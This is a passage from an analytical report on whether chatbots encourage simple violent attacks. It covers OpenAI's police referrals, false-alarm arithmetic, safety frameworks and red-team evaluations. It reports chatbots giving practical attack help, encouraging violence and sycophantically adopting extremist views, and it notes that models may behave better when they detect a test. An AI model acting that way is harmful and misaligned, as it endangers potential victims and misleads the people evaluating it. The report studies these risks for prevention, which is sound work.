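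In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals. Rijo notes that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. The total alone can't confirm OpenAI's claim that the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots.

OpenAI announced further measures at the end of October. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user appears fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several such chats (Reuters, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push*, 2026). Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if it deactivates the teenager's account over violence (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026). The alerts again involve a person who can object, but they would be dangerous if the parent were the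 intended victim, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker killed her own mother.

Varga writes that no regulation required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge account. The lawsuits instead accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attacker. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI moved to dismiss them on 7 December 2026, arguing that it lacks the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. That duty goes back to *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect such a person.

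OpenAI's argument is fairly strong for the vast majority of users, because no employee has heard of them, whereas a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge danger. The argument is weaker for an account that trained staff had read and, according to the complaints, wanted to report. *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Proctor, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers also say the cases belong in British Columbia, so the location of the court that will decide the question is in dispute.

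Privacy law generally permits emergency reports but does not require them. A US federal statute lets communications providers disclose messages to the government if they believe in good faith that someone's life is in danger, and Canada's federal privacy act has a similar exception. However, Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they learn something that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. It is unclear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted information.

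### The arithmetic of false alarms

A company that reported every alarming conversation would overwhelm the police with reports about harmless people. Suppose a hypothetical service has a billion users, 100 of whom will carry out an attack in the coming year. Its software checks each user once, with a sensitivity of 99 percent (it flags 99 percent of the attackers) and a specificity of 99.9 percent (it correctly ignores 99.9 percent of everyone else).

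The software flags 99 of the 100 attackers. It also flags 0.1 percent of the other 999,999,900 users, or about a million people. The share of flagged users who are attackers is

99 / (99 + 1,000,000),

or about 1 in 10,000. No real system for predicting violence is likely to be this accurate, and the example generously assumes that every attacker uses the service and reveals something.

Human review is practical at this scale. If each flag took ten minutes to read, a million flags would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 100 full-time reviewers. If they dismissed 99 percent of the false alarms and kept 90 percent of the true ones, about 10,000 harmless users and 89 attackers would remain, so 1 in 113 would be an attacker.

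Repeated signals can help even more if their errors are independent. If the software checked everyone twice and acted only on people flagged both times, it would act on about 1,000 harmless users and 98 attackers. But someone who writes crime novels will set off the software again and again. If one in ten of the false alarms recurred, 100,000 harmless users would be flagged both times.

| Method | Attackers flagged | Other users flagged | Share who are attackers |
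|---|---|---|---|
| One automated flag | 99 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One flag, then human review | 89 | 10,000 | 1 in 113 |
| Two flags with independent errors | 98 | 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| Two flags, with one in ten false alarms recurring | 98 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same two flags, then human review | 88 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |

An impulsive person may also attack before a second flag comes. Changes between flags may be more informative than repeated flags. Varga recommends looking for escalation over weeks or months, such as growing fixation or a grievance that narrows to one target. These changes resemble the signs of rehearsal described earlier, and nobody has published evidence that software can detect them reliably.

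The base rate is a good reason not to report every flag, but it is a weaker defence of the decision in June 2025. Software had already flagged that account and a team had reviewed it, so its risk was probably far higher than that of a typical flagged user. The user's return after the ban would have been another signal if OpenAI had connected the two accounts.

Even a small chance of an attack can justify a report if the harm would be large. Suppose the company reported everyone left after one flag and human review, each attack would have killed five people, and the police stopped half of the attackers. The police would then save one life for about every 45 people reported. Whether that justifies the reports depends on how the police treat the people who were not planning an attack. A short conversation with a trained officer is a modest burden, but an armed raid could get someone killed.

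Real referrals are much rarer than in the example. At its late-2026 rate, OpenAI would make about 800 a year, some of them for offences other than planned attacks. The count of false alarms would also be hard to interpret, because someone who gives up an attack after a police visit looks the same afterwards as someone who never intended one.

### Privacy objections

The most obvious objection is that the system exposes innocent people's private conversations. In the example, reviewers read the conversations of about a million people who would not have attacked anyone. Some would be describing unwanted thoughts, writing fiction or venting about an abusive relative. Strangers still read these conversations, even though OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user information and binds them to confidentiality.

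Being reported to law enforcement can be much worse for a user. Rijo describes a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who was accused of spending two months discussing plans with a chatbot to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and banned him from approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. The referral may have saved the boy's life, or it may have led to the detention of an innocent man over what he typed.

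The lawyer also says that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. His messages alone are poor evidence of intent, because the replies might show that he was answering a question, continuing a story or going along with a suggestion, or that he ignored repeated refusals.

The case also crossed a border, and a company that sends reports to police forces around the world has to consider how each will treat the person reported. In some countries, the police might use a report about violence against officials to pursue a peaceful critic of the government.

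Monitoring could also discourage the disclosures it depends on. Users deserve to know that staff might read their messages and call the police, but once they knew, some would stop talking about violence and others would move to a model that no company monitors. Those who moved might include the most careful planners, and people who wanted help with frightening thoughts might tell no one.

Varga accepts that people would rightly object to a referral system based on secret, discretionary judgement. He proposes defined thresholds, documented criteria and decisions that others can audit afterwards. Audits would also need to cover the cases a company decided not to report, since the Tumbler Ridge account would have appeared only there. Reviewing those cases means keeping private conversations longer and showing them to more people, even though most of the users who wrote them never hurt anyone.

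## Whether current evaluations cover these channels

Monitoring can find a dangerous user only after that person has started talking to a chatbot, whereas tests before release could show whether a model tends to encourage such people. Companies apply their strictest measures to the risks in their safety frameworks, the published rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches them. These frameworks deal with possible catastrophes, so they leave out most simple attacks. Other organisations have tested how chatbots respond to users who talk about violence, but they scored the replies. Nobody has measured how such replies affect someone considering an attack.

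### What the frameworks count

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations under a California law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Its four risk categories are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

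Most simple attacks fall far below this threshold. Of those described earlier, only the Nice truck attack and the Harvest Festival shooting killed more than 50 people. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight, and all the completed terrorist attacks in the EU in 2025 killed six in total. The threshold also applies to each incident separately, so deaths from small attacks aren't added together. If a chatbot caused 40 extra stabbings a year and each killed two people, 80 people would die, but no single attack would come near the threshold. The word "including" lets OpenAI consider smaller harms, but none of the four categories describes an ordinary stabbing or ramming.

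Harmful manipulation is the category that comes closest to covering the non-informational channels. OpenAI defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, and gives influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples. In each of these, someone sets out to manipulate other people, so the definition is a poor fit for a sycophantic chatbot that keeps agreeing with one angry user without anyone having planned it.

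OpenAI also calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three categories and describes three tiers of capability for each, but it has no such tiers for manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing a model beforehand.

OpenAI also has an older set of rules, its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) announced that the company would handle persuasion outside that framework. Persuasion now comes under OpenAI's general rules for model behavior, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

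To be tracked under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a capability should pose a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. A chatbot could plausibly contribute to a stabbing, and death is irremediable. But a stabbing is not severe by the standards of these frameworks, and nobody has a good way to measure a chatbot's effect on someone's motivation. The "net new" criterion has the same weakness as knowledge uplift. It would exclude a chatbot that caused more deaths by leading more people to use a familiar method, because the kind of threat would not be new.

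Google's rules come a little closer to covering these channels. Flynn, King and Dragan announced a new danger level for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025). The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies it to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people. The change must also be likely to cause additional harm "at severe scale". This wording suits long conversations and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so in principle many small attacks could count.

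However, Google lists manipulation under misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model to cause harm. In Tumbler Ridge, the attacker talked to ChatGPT herself, and nobody else was using it to manipulate her. Google also marks this level as exploratory and gives no figure for severe harm.

In April 2026, Google added lower "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. These levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that might undermine human control. There is no tracked level for manipulation, although Google may add levels for other risks later. A tracked level for manipulation would be a sensible place to include the encouragement of simple attacks, because Google would then have to assess that risk without treating attacks such as stabbings as catastrophes.

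Government testing has similar gaps. According to *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with the major companies to test models before release. The agreements cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons on the assumption that terrorist misuse will fall under one of the three, but a knife attack would not.

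### The case for leaving simple attacks out

Companies have a good reason to limit these frameworks to catastrophes. A framework can stop them from releasing a model, and any capable chatbot might contribute to a stabbing somewhere. If that risk were enough to block a release, companies could release no capable chatbot, including those that talk more people out of violence than into it. Google points out that its other safety practices deal with risks outside the framework, and OpenAI has usage rules and a process for reporting users to the police.

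This defence justifies a high threshold for withholding a model, but it doesn't justify leaving the effect untested. A framework commits a company to assessing a risk before release and having senior staff review the result. A usage policy prohibits people from planning violence with a chatbot, but it doesn't require the company to find out how the chatbot behaves when they do.

Monitoring after release also detects faults only after users have encountered them. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after concerns that its agreeableness was validating negative emotions and reinforcing harmful beliefs (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026, *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*). A test for sycophancy towards angry or distressed users might have caught the problem before release.

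*Guardrails Under Test* also argues that focusing on speculative catastrophes takes attention and money away from harms that are already happening. The competition for money is probably smaller than this suggests. The Active Site laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and a few thousand scripted conversations should cost far less. A company could afford them without cutting its work on biological weapons risk.

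### Ten chatbots and 18 scenarios

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran the best-known outside test with CNN in November and December 2025. Its researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and put 18 scenarios to ten chatbots, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings, and Security Management also lists knife attacks. Each scenario had four questions, and the last two asked for practical help. This made 720 exchanges in total, according to Peq42's *AI chatbots help teen users plan shootings in new investigation*.

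The chatbots gave practical assistance about 75 percent of the time and discouraged violence about 12 percent of the time. According to Briefly's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes*, the group counted a reply as discouragement if it recognised the violent intent and warned about safety, morality or the law. Anthropic's Claude was the only chatbot that discouraged users reliably, doing so 76 percent of the time. If each chatbot had the same number of exchanges, the other nine discouraged users about 5 percent of the time on average.

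Claude refused to help in 68 percent of cases and discouraged violence in more. If both figures cover the same exchanges, it sometimes argued against violence without refusing the request. Refusal probably matters more than discouragement for a bombing, but discouragement is more useful for a stabbing, because a refusal withholds little that the person doesn't already know.

Active encouragement was much rarer than assistance. The companion app Character.AI encouraged violence in seven test cases, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. It suggested violence against a health insurance executive and a US senator, although the user hadn't asked for a method.

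Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* describes the results as striking but limited in scope and statistical rigour. The averages give each chatbot equal weight, although some have far more users than others. The testers claimed to be 13, and chatbots may treat adults differently. The results are also a year old.

The group's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said that a user can move "within minutes" from a vague violent impulse to a more detailed plan. The test shows that chatbots would supply material for such a plan. But it can't show whether a chatbot would lead a person with a vague impulse to start planning, because the testers had no violent impulse and each scenario led up to practical questions regardless of how the chatbot had replied.

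### Single questions about terrorism

In July 2026 the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism published a larger test in *AI Terrorism Blind Spot*, covering 27 models and almost 2,500 prompts, each a single question with no follow-up. The models refused 57 percent of the time. In another 15 percent of replies, the model began with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway, so a test that looked for refusals only in the opening words would have overstated how safe the models were.

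Around a third of the replies gave what the organisation calls usable uplift. The organisation judged this by having software run equivalent web searches and comparing the results with the model's replies. This is a sensible check on whether the information was easy to find elsewhere, but it doesn't measure knowledge uplift in the trials' sense, because nobody tried to carry out a task with the replies.

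Models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons or getting firearms. If only knowledge matters, this difference is fairly reasonable, because bomb instructions teach far more than advice about a knife. But some of the prompts stated an intention to cause harm. A chatbot that helps with such a plan treats it as an ordinary task, which might encourage the user even if the reply contains nothing new.

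*Guardrails Under Test*, which describes the same test, makes a similar argument about encouragement. A model that refuses technical instructions may still remove a doubt, improve the user's reasons for choosing a target, or make the user feel that somebody takes the plan seriously, and these effects could add up over a long conversation. The argument is plausible, but the test can't support it because every conversation ended after one reply. Tech Against Terrorism plans to include longer conversations in later versions.

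The first version covered only 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of terrorist misuse that Tech Against Terrorism has identified. The organisation also offers to help developers build its categories into their own tests, so it has an interest in showing that existing tests are inadequate. That doesn't make its results wrong, but independent researchers should try to replicate them.

### Ten turns with an extremist user

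In a study funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, Dukić and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested longer conversations with six general-purpose chatbots, three AI companions, and Arya, a chatbot from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Two analysts each held nine conversations with every chatbot, one for each combination of subject (antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants) and stage of radicalisation. The user was curious or aggrieved at the first stage, already held extremist beliefs at the second, and wanted to act on them at the third.

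Each conversation had up to ten prompts, and together the conversations produced about 1,800 replies. Both analysts scored every reply from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk) and then discussed their disagreements. A 4 meant the reply clearly reinforced harmful beliefs or hostility, and a 5 meant it endorsed or facilitated harm.

| Type of chatbot | Chatbots tested | Average risk score | Replies scored 4 or higher | Share of that type's replies |
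|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 6 | 1.5 | 21 | 2% |
| Companion | 3 | 2.0 | 33 | 6% |
| Arya | 1 | 4.2 | 162 | 90% |

Excluding Arya, about 55 percent of replies challenged the user or set a boundary. About 20 percent affirmed the user's view without challenging it, and fewer than 2 percent encouraged or escalated it. A test for incitement alone would have missed most of the agreement, which could strengthen a grievance.

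The average risk score, again without Arya, rose from 1.6 at the first reply to 2.1 at the tenth. The score of the companion app Nomi rose most, by 1.5 points from 1.4. In some conversations Nomi rejected an extremist claim at first but had adopted it by the end. Claude's average did not rise.

However, some of the increase could come from harder questions rather than safeguards wearing down, because the analysts chose many of their later prompts themselves and pressed harder where they noticed weak or inconsistent replies. There were also only 18 conversations with each chatbot, and replies within a conversation influence one another, so a few bad conversations could account for much of a chatbot's score.

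The chatbots were no more cautious with users who wanted to act. The nine mainstream chatbots averaged 1.8 at the first stage, 1.6 at the second and 1.7 at the third. Some replies at the last stage may have concerned lawful political action, since not all of the analysts' opening questions mentioned violence. Even so, chatbots would ideally distinguish more clearly between someone with a vague complaint and someone looking for a way to act on hatred.

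Ten turns is a long test by current standards, but the Windsor Castle attacker exchanged about five thousand messages with his chatbot. The subjects were also ideological, whereas most shooters in the FBI study had a personal grievance. Dukić and colleagues acknowledge there is little data on whether conversations about extremism lead to action.

### Which channels the tests cover

A test can score a model's words or measure their effect on people. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a study of the second kind. Researchers randomly assigned participants to explicit steering by an AI, non-explicit steering, or a comparison group without AI. They measured participants' attitudes before and after, observed their behaviour, and then debriefed them. Like the persuasion experiments described earlier, this study can show a real effect on people, but it covers manipulation in general and doesn't test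 for violence.

The table codes the main tests by channel. "Partly" means that a test touches on a channel without measuring it separately.

| Test | Information | Motivation | Target | Confidence | Rehearsal | Secrecy | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trials | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No | Effect on people |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Words |
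| Tech Against Terrorism | Yes | No | Unclear | No | No | Partly | Words |
| Mother Jones's simulated conversation | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | Words |
| Dukić and colleagues | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Words |
| Google DeepMind | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | Effect on people |

Tech Against Terrorism asked models about operational security, which includes keeping a plan hidden, and scored the information they gave. It did not test whether a chatbot would take the place of a friend who might have raised the alarm. Dukić and colleagues recorded whether replies offered guidance or sources of support, and some replies suggested talking to a trusted person.

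Mother Jones reported a single simulated conversation, which isn't enough to tell how often chatbots behave that way. Its reviewer checked whether the replies addressed the user's doubts, but none of the larger tests scored this. It would be one of the most useful things to know about a chatbot talking to a hesitant attacker.

Current evaluations cover rehearsal the least. None of the large tests measured whether a chatbot would keep writing scenes in which the same user attacks the same place, although this happened in both the Tumbler Ridge and Texas cases.

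### Why scoring words is not enough

Scoring a chatbot's replies shows how often it encourages or discourages violence. To estimate the effect on attacks, we would also need to know how much each kind of reply changes what people do.

Suppose that a million people tell a chatbot about violent thoughts. The chatbot discourages 55 percent of them, encourages 3 percent, and has no effect on the rest. The first figure is about the share of mainstream chatbots' replies that challenged the user or set a boundary in the test by Dukić and colleagues, and the other figures in this example are invented. If encouragement makes one in 1,000 of those who receive it attack, it adds 30 attacks. If discouragement prevents one attack for every 10,000 people who receive it, it prevents 55, so the chatbot reduces the total by 25. But if encouragement makes one in 500 attack, it adds 60 attacks, and the total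 rises by five.

The replies are identical in both versions of the example, so we can't determine whether the chatbot causes or prevents violence overall by scoring them. Scores are still useful for comparing models. If one chatbot encourages violence less often and discourages it more often than another, it is very probably safer for these users, even if we don't know the exact effects.

Companies could therefore start by publishing such scores before each release. Better evidence about the effects would take longer to gather, and each method has drawbacks.

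### Longer conversations with simulated users

The easiest improvement is to test each channel separately in long conversations. Researchers could write characters with the help of threat assessors and record how the chatbot responds to them at important moments over dozens or hundreds of turns. Software would play the characters, so no real person would be at risk.

| Channel | The simulated user | Worrying response | Better response |
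|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Describes a grievance against someone | Agrees that the other person deserves to suffer | Brings in the other person's point of view |
| Target | Is angry at an institution in general | Helps narrow the anger to a person or place | Suggests a complaint, an appeal or advice |
| Confidence | Doubts that they could go through with it | Reassures them that they could | Supports the doubt and asks about it |
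| Rehearsal | Keeps returning to the same violent scene | Continues the scene each time | Stops and asks what is happening in their life |
| Secrecy | Has told nobody else | Promises to keep the secret | Urges them to tell someone they trust |

The design should separate the length of a conversation from the difficulty of the questions. Researchers could give a chatbot the same message early in one conversation and late in another. If it responds well on the second turn but badly on the hundredth, the turns in between made the difference. Researchers could then fill those turns with friendly small talk in some conversations and repeated complaints in others, to learn which weakens the response.

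Simulated users may not behave like real ones. A real person might get bored, change the subject or take offence, whereas software can continue indefinitely. Threat assessors could compare the simulated conversations with real ones from their cases, but they might have few real ones. A chatbot might also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

Publishing the conversations would also let companies train their models to pass those particular tests and let would-be attackers learn which approaches had worked. Researchers could keep the conversations private, replace them regularly and publish only the rates. Outsiders would then have to trust the researchers' scoring unless a second team could check it.

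### Outcomes short of violence

An experiment on violence itself would be unethical, so researchers would have to measure proxies that they can study safely and that might change before someone becomes violent. The obvious ones are how certain people are that they have been wronged, how hostile they feel, and whether they are willing to seek help.

For example, researchers could recruit people who are in a dispute at work and have no thoughts of violence. Half would discuss the dispute for several weeks with an existing chatbot, and half with a version designed to raise the other side's view and suggest talking to someone. The researchers would then offer everyone a free meeting with a mediator and count how many from each group came. The experiment would not have to give anyone a worse chatbot than they could already use.

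Attendance is a better outcome to measure than stated intention, because what people say and what they do can differ, as they did in the petition experiments. But measuring real behaviour requires many participants. If 35 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second came to the meeting, researchers would need about 1,470 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

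The main objection is that these outcomes may have little to do with violence. Skipping a meeting about a dispute with a colleague does not mean someone is planning a shooting. Threat assessment teams could test the connection by recording the same measures for the people they already follow. The proxies would be more convincing if people usually became more certain and less willing to accept help before they began to prepare an attack.

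An ethics board would also probably insist on excluding people in crisis, who may be the most easily influenced, so the results would cover the users of least concern here. Studies of people already receiving treatment might partly fill this gap, provided both groups kept seeing their clinicians and both chatbots discouraged violence.

### Audits of real conversations

Researchers can test how a chatbot responds to provocation, but they need real conversations to measure how often it responds that way in ordinary use. Dukić and colleagues recommend that companies regularly review samples of anonymised conversations, under procedures that outsiders can audit. They also want independent researchers to have legal access to high-risk systems.

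Auditors could draw a random sample of conversations in which users mention wanting to hurt somebody, then score the replies by channel to learn how often the chatbot discouraged violence, continued a violent story or promised secrecy. They could also compare conversations from before and after a company changed its model. The withdrawal of the overly agreeable GPT-4o would have been a good opportunity for this, although new versions differ in many ways and auditors couldn't attribute the whole difference in replies to sycophancy.

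Auditors need large samples to estimate how often rare failures happen. If they read 3,000 conversations and found no encouragement of violence, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence limit. On a service with a million such conversations a year, that rate would mean 1,000 cases. Software could search the conversations the auditors didn't read, but it would be more likely to miss subtle agreement than a call to violence.

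Audits would seriously intrude on users' privacy, as police referrals do. Removing a name does not make a conversation anonymous if the user has described their family, job and town. Auditors could work on the company's own computers and take away only totals, which would reduce the risk of leaks but still let strangers read intimate conversations. The company should not choose the sample, since it would have an incentive to leave out the worst replies.

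An audit also measures only what users write. If a user stops talking about violence after a good reply, the auditors can't tell whether the person changed their mind or moved to another chatbot. A follow-up survey could ask users who agree to take part, but anyone still planning an attack would be unlikely to answer honestly.

### Comparing attackers with similar users

The case-control study proposed earlier, which would match attackers with similar people who did not attack, would come closest to measuring an effect on violence. Comparing what chatbots wrote to people in each group would be more informative than comparing how many people used one, because a chatbot might discourage most users from violence and encourage a few, and these effects could cancel out in a comparison based only on use.

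Tech Against Terrorism keeps a list of more than 30 public cases in which people used AI as an operational assistant in terrorism or mass violence, with more than 70 deaths in total. The list has the same selection problem as the seven cases coded earlier. To avoid it, researchers would need a list of all attackers in some place and period, including those who never used a chatbot.

Only a large effect would be easy to detect. Suppose 20 percent of the comparison group had received replies that encouraged violence, and researchers found four comparable people for each attacker. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that triples the odds of attack, they would need about 45 attackers. To detect a 50 percent increase in the odds, they would need about 350. At the EU's 2025 rate of 45 attacks a year, with one attacker per attack and full access to everyone's conversations, it would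 take a year to find enough attackers to detect the larger effect and nearly eight years for the smaller one.

Even a clear difference could be misleading, because people who have already decided to attack may ask for encouragement more insistently and therefore get more of it. Researchers could reduce this problem by looking only at conversations that precede any sign of intent, such as choosing a target or getting a weapon, but they would then miss later encouragement, when a wavering attacker might need it most.

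The comparison group raises its own ethical problem. Its members would have serious grievances or a history of violent talk, but would not have attacked anyone. Researchers could ask for their consent, though people who agreed might differ from those who refused. Without consent, the study would expose the private conversations of people who had done nothing wrong, possibly to researchers working with the police. A separate body could hold the data, remove identifying details and promise not to pass anything on, but it would need a rule for what to do if it found a current plan to kill someone.
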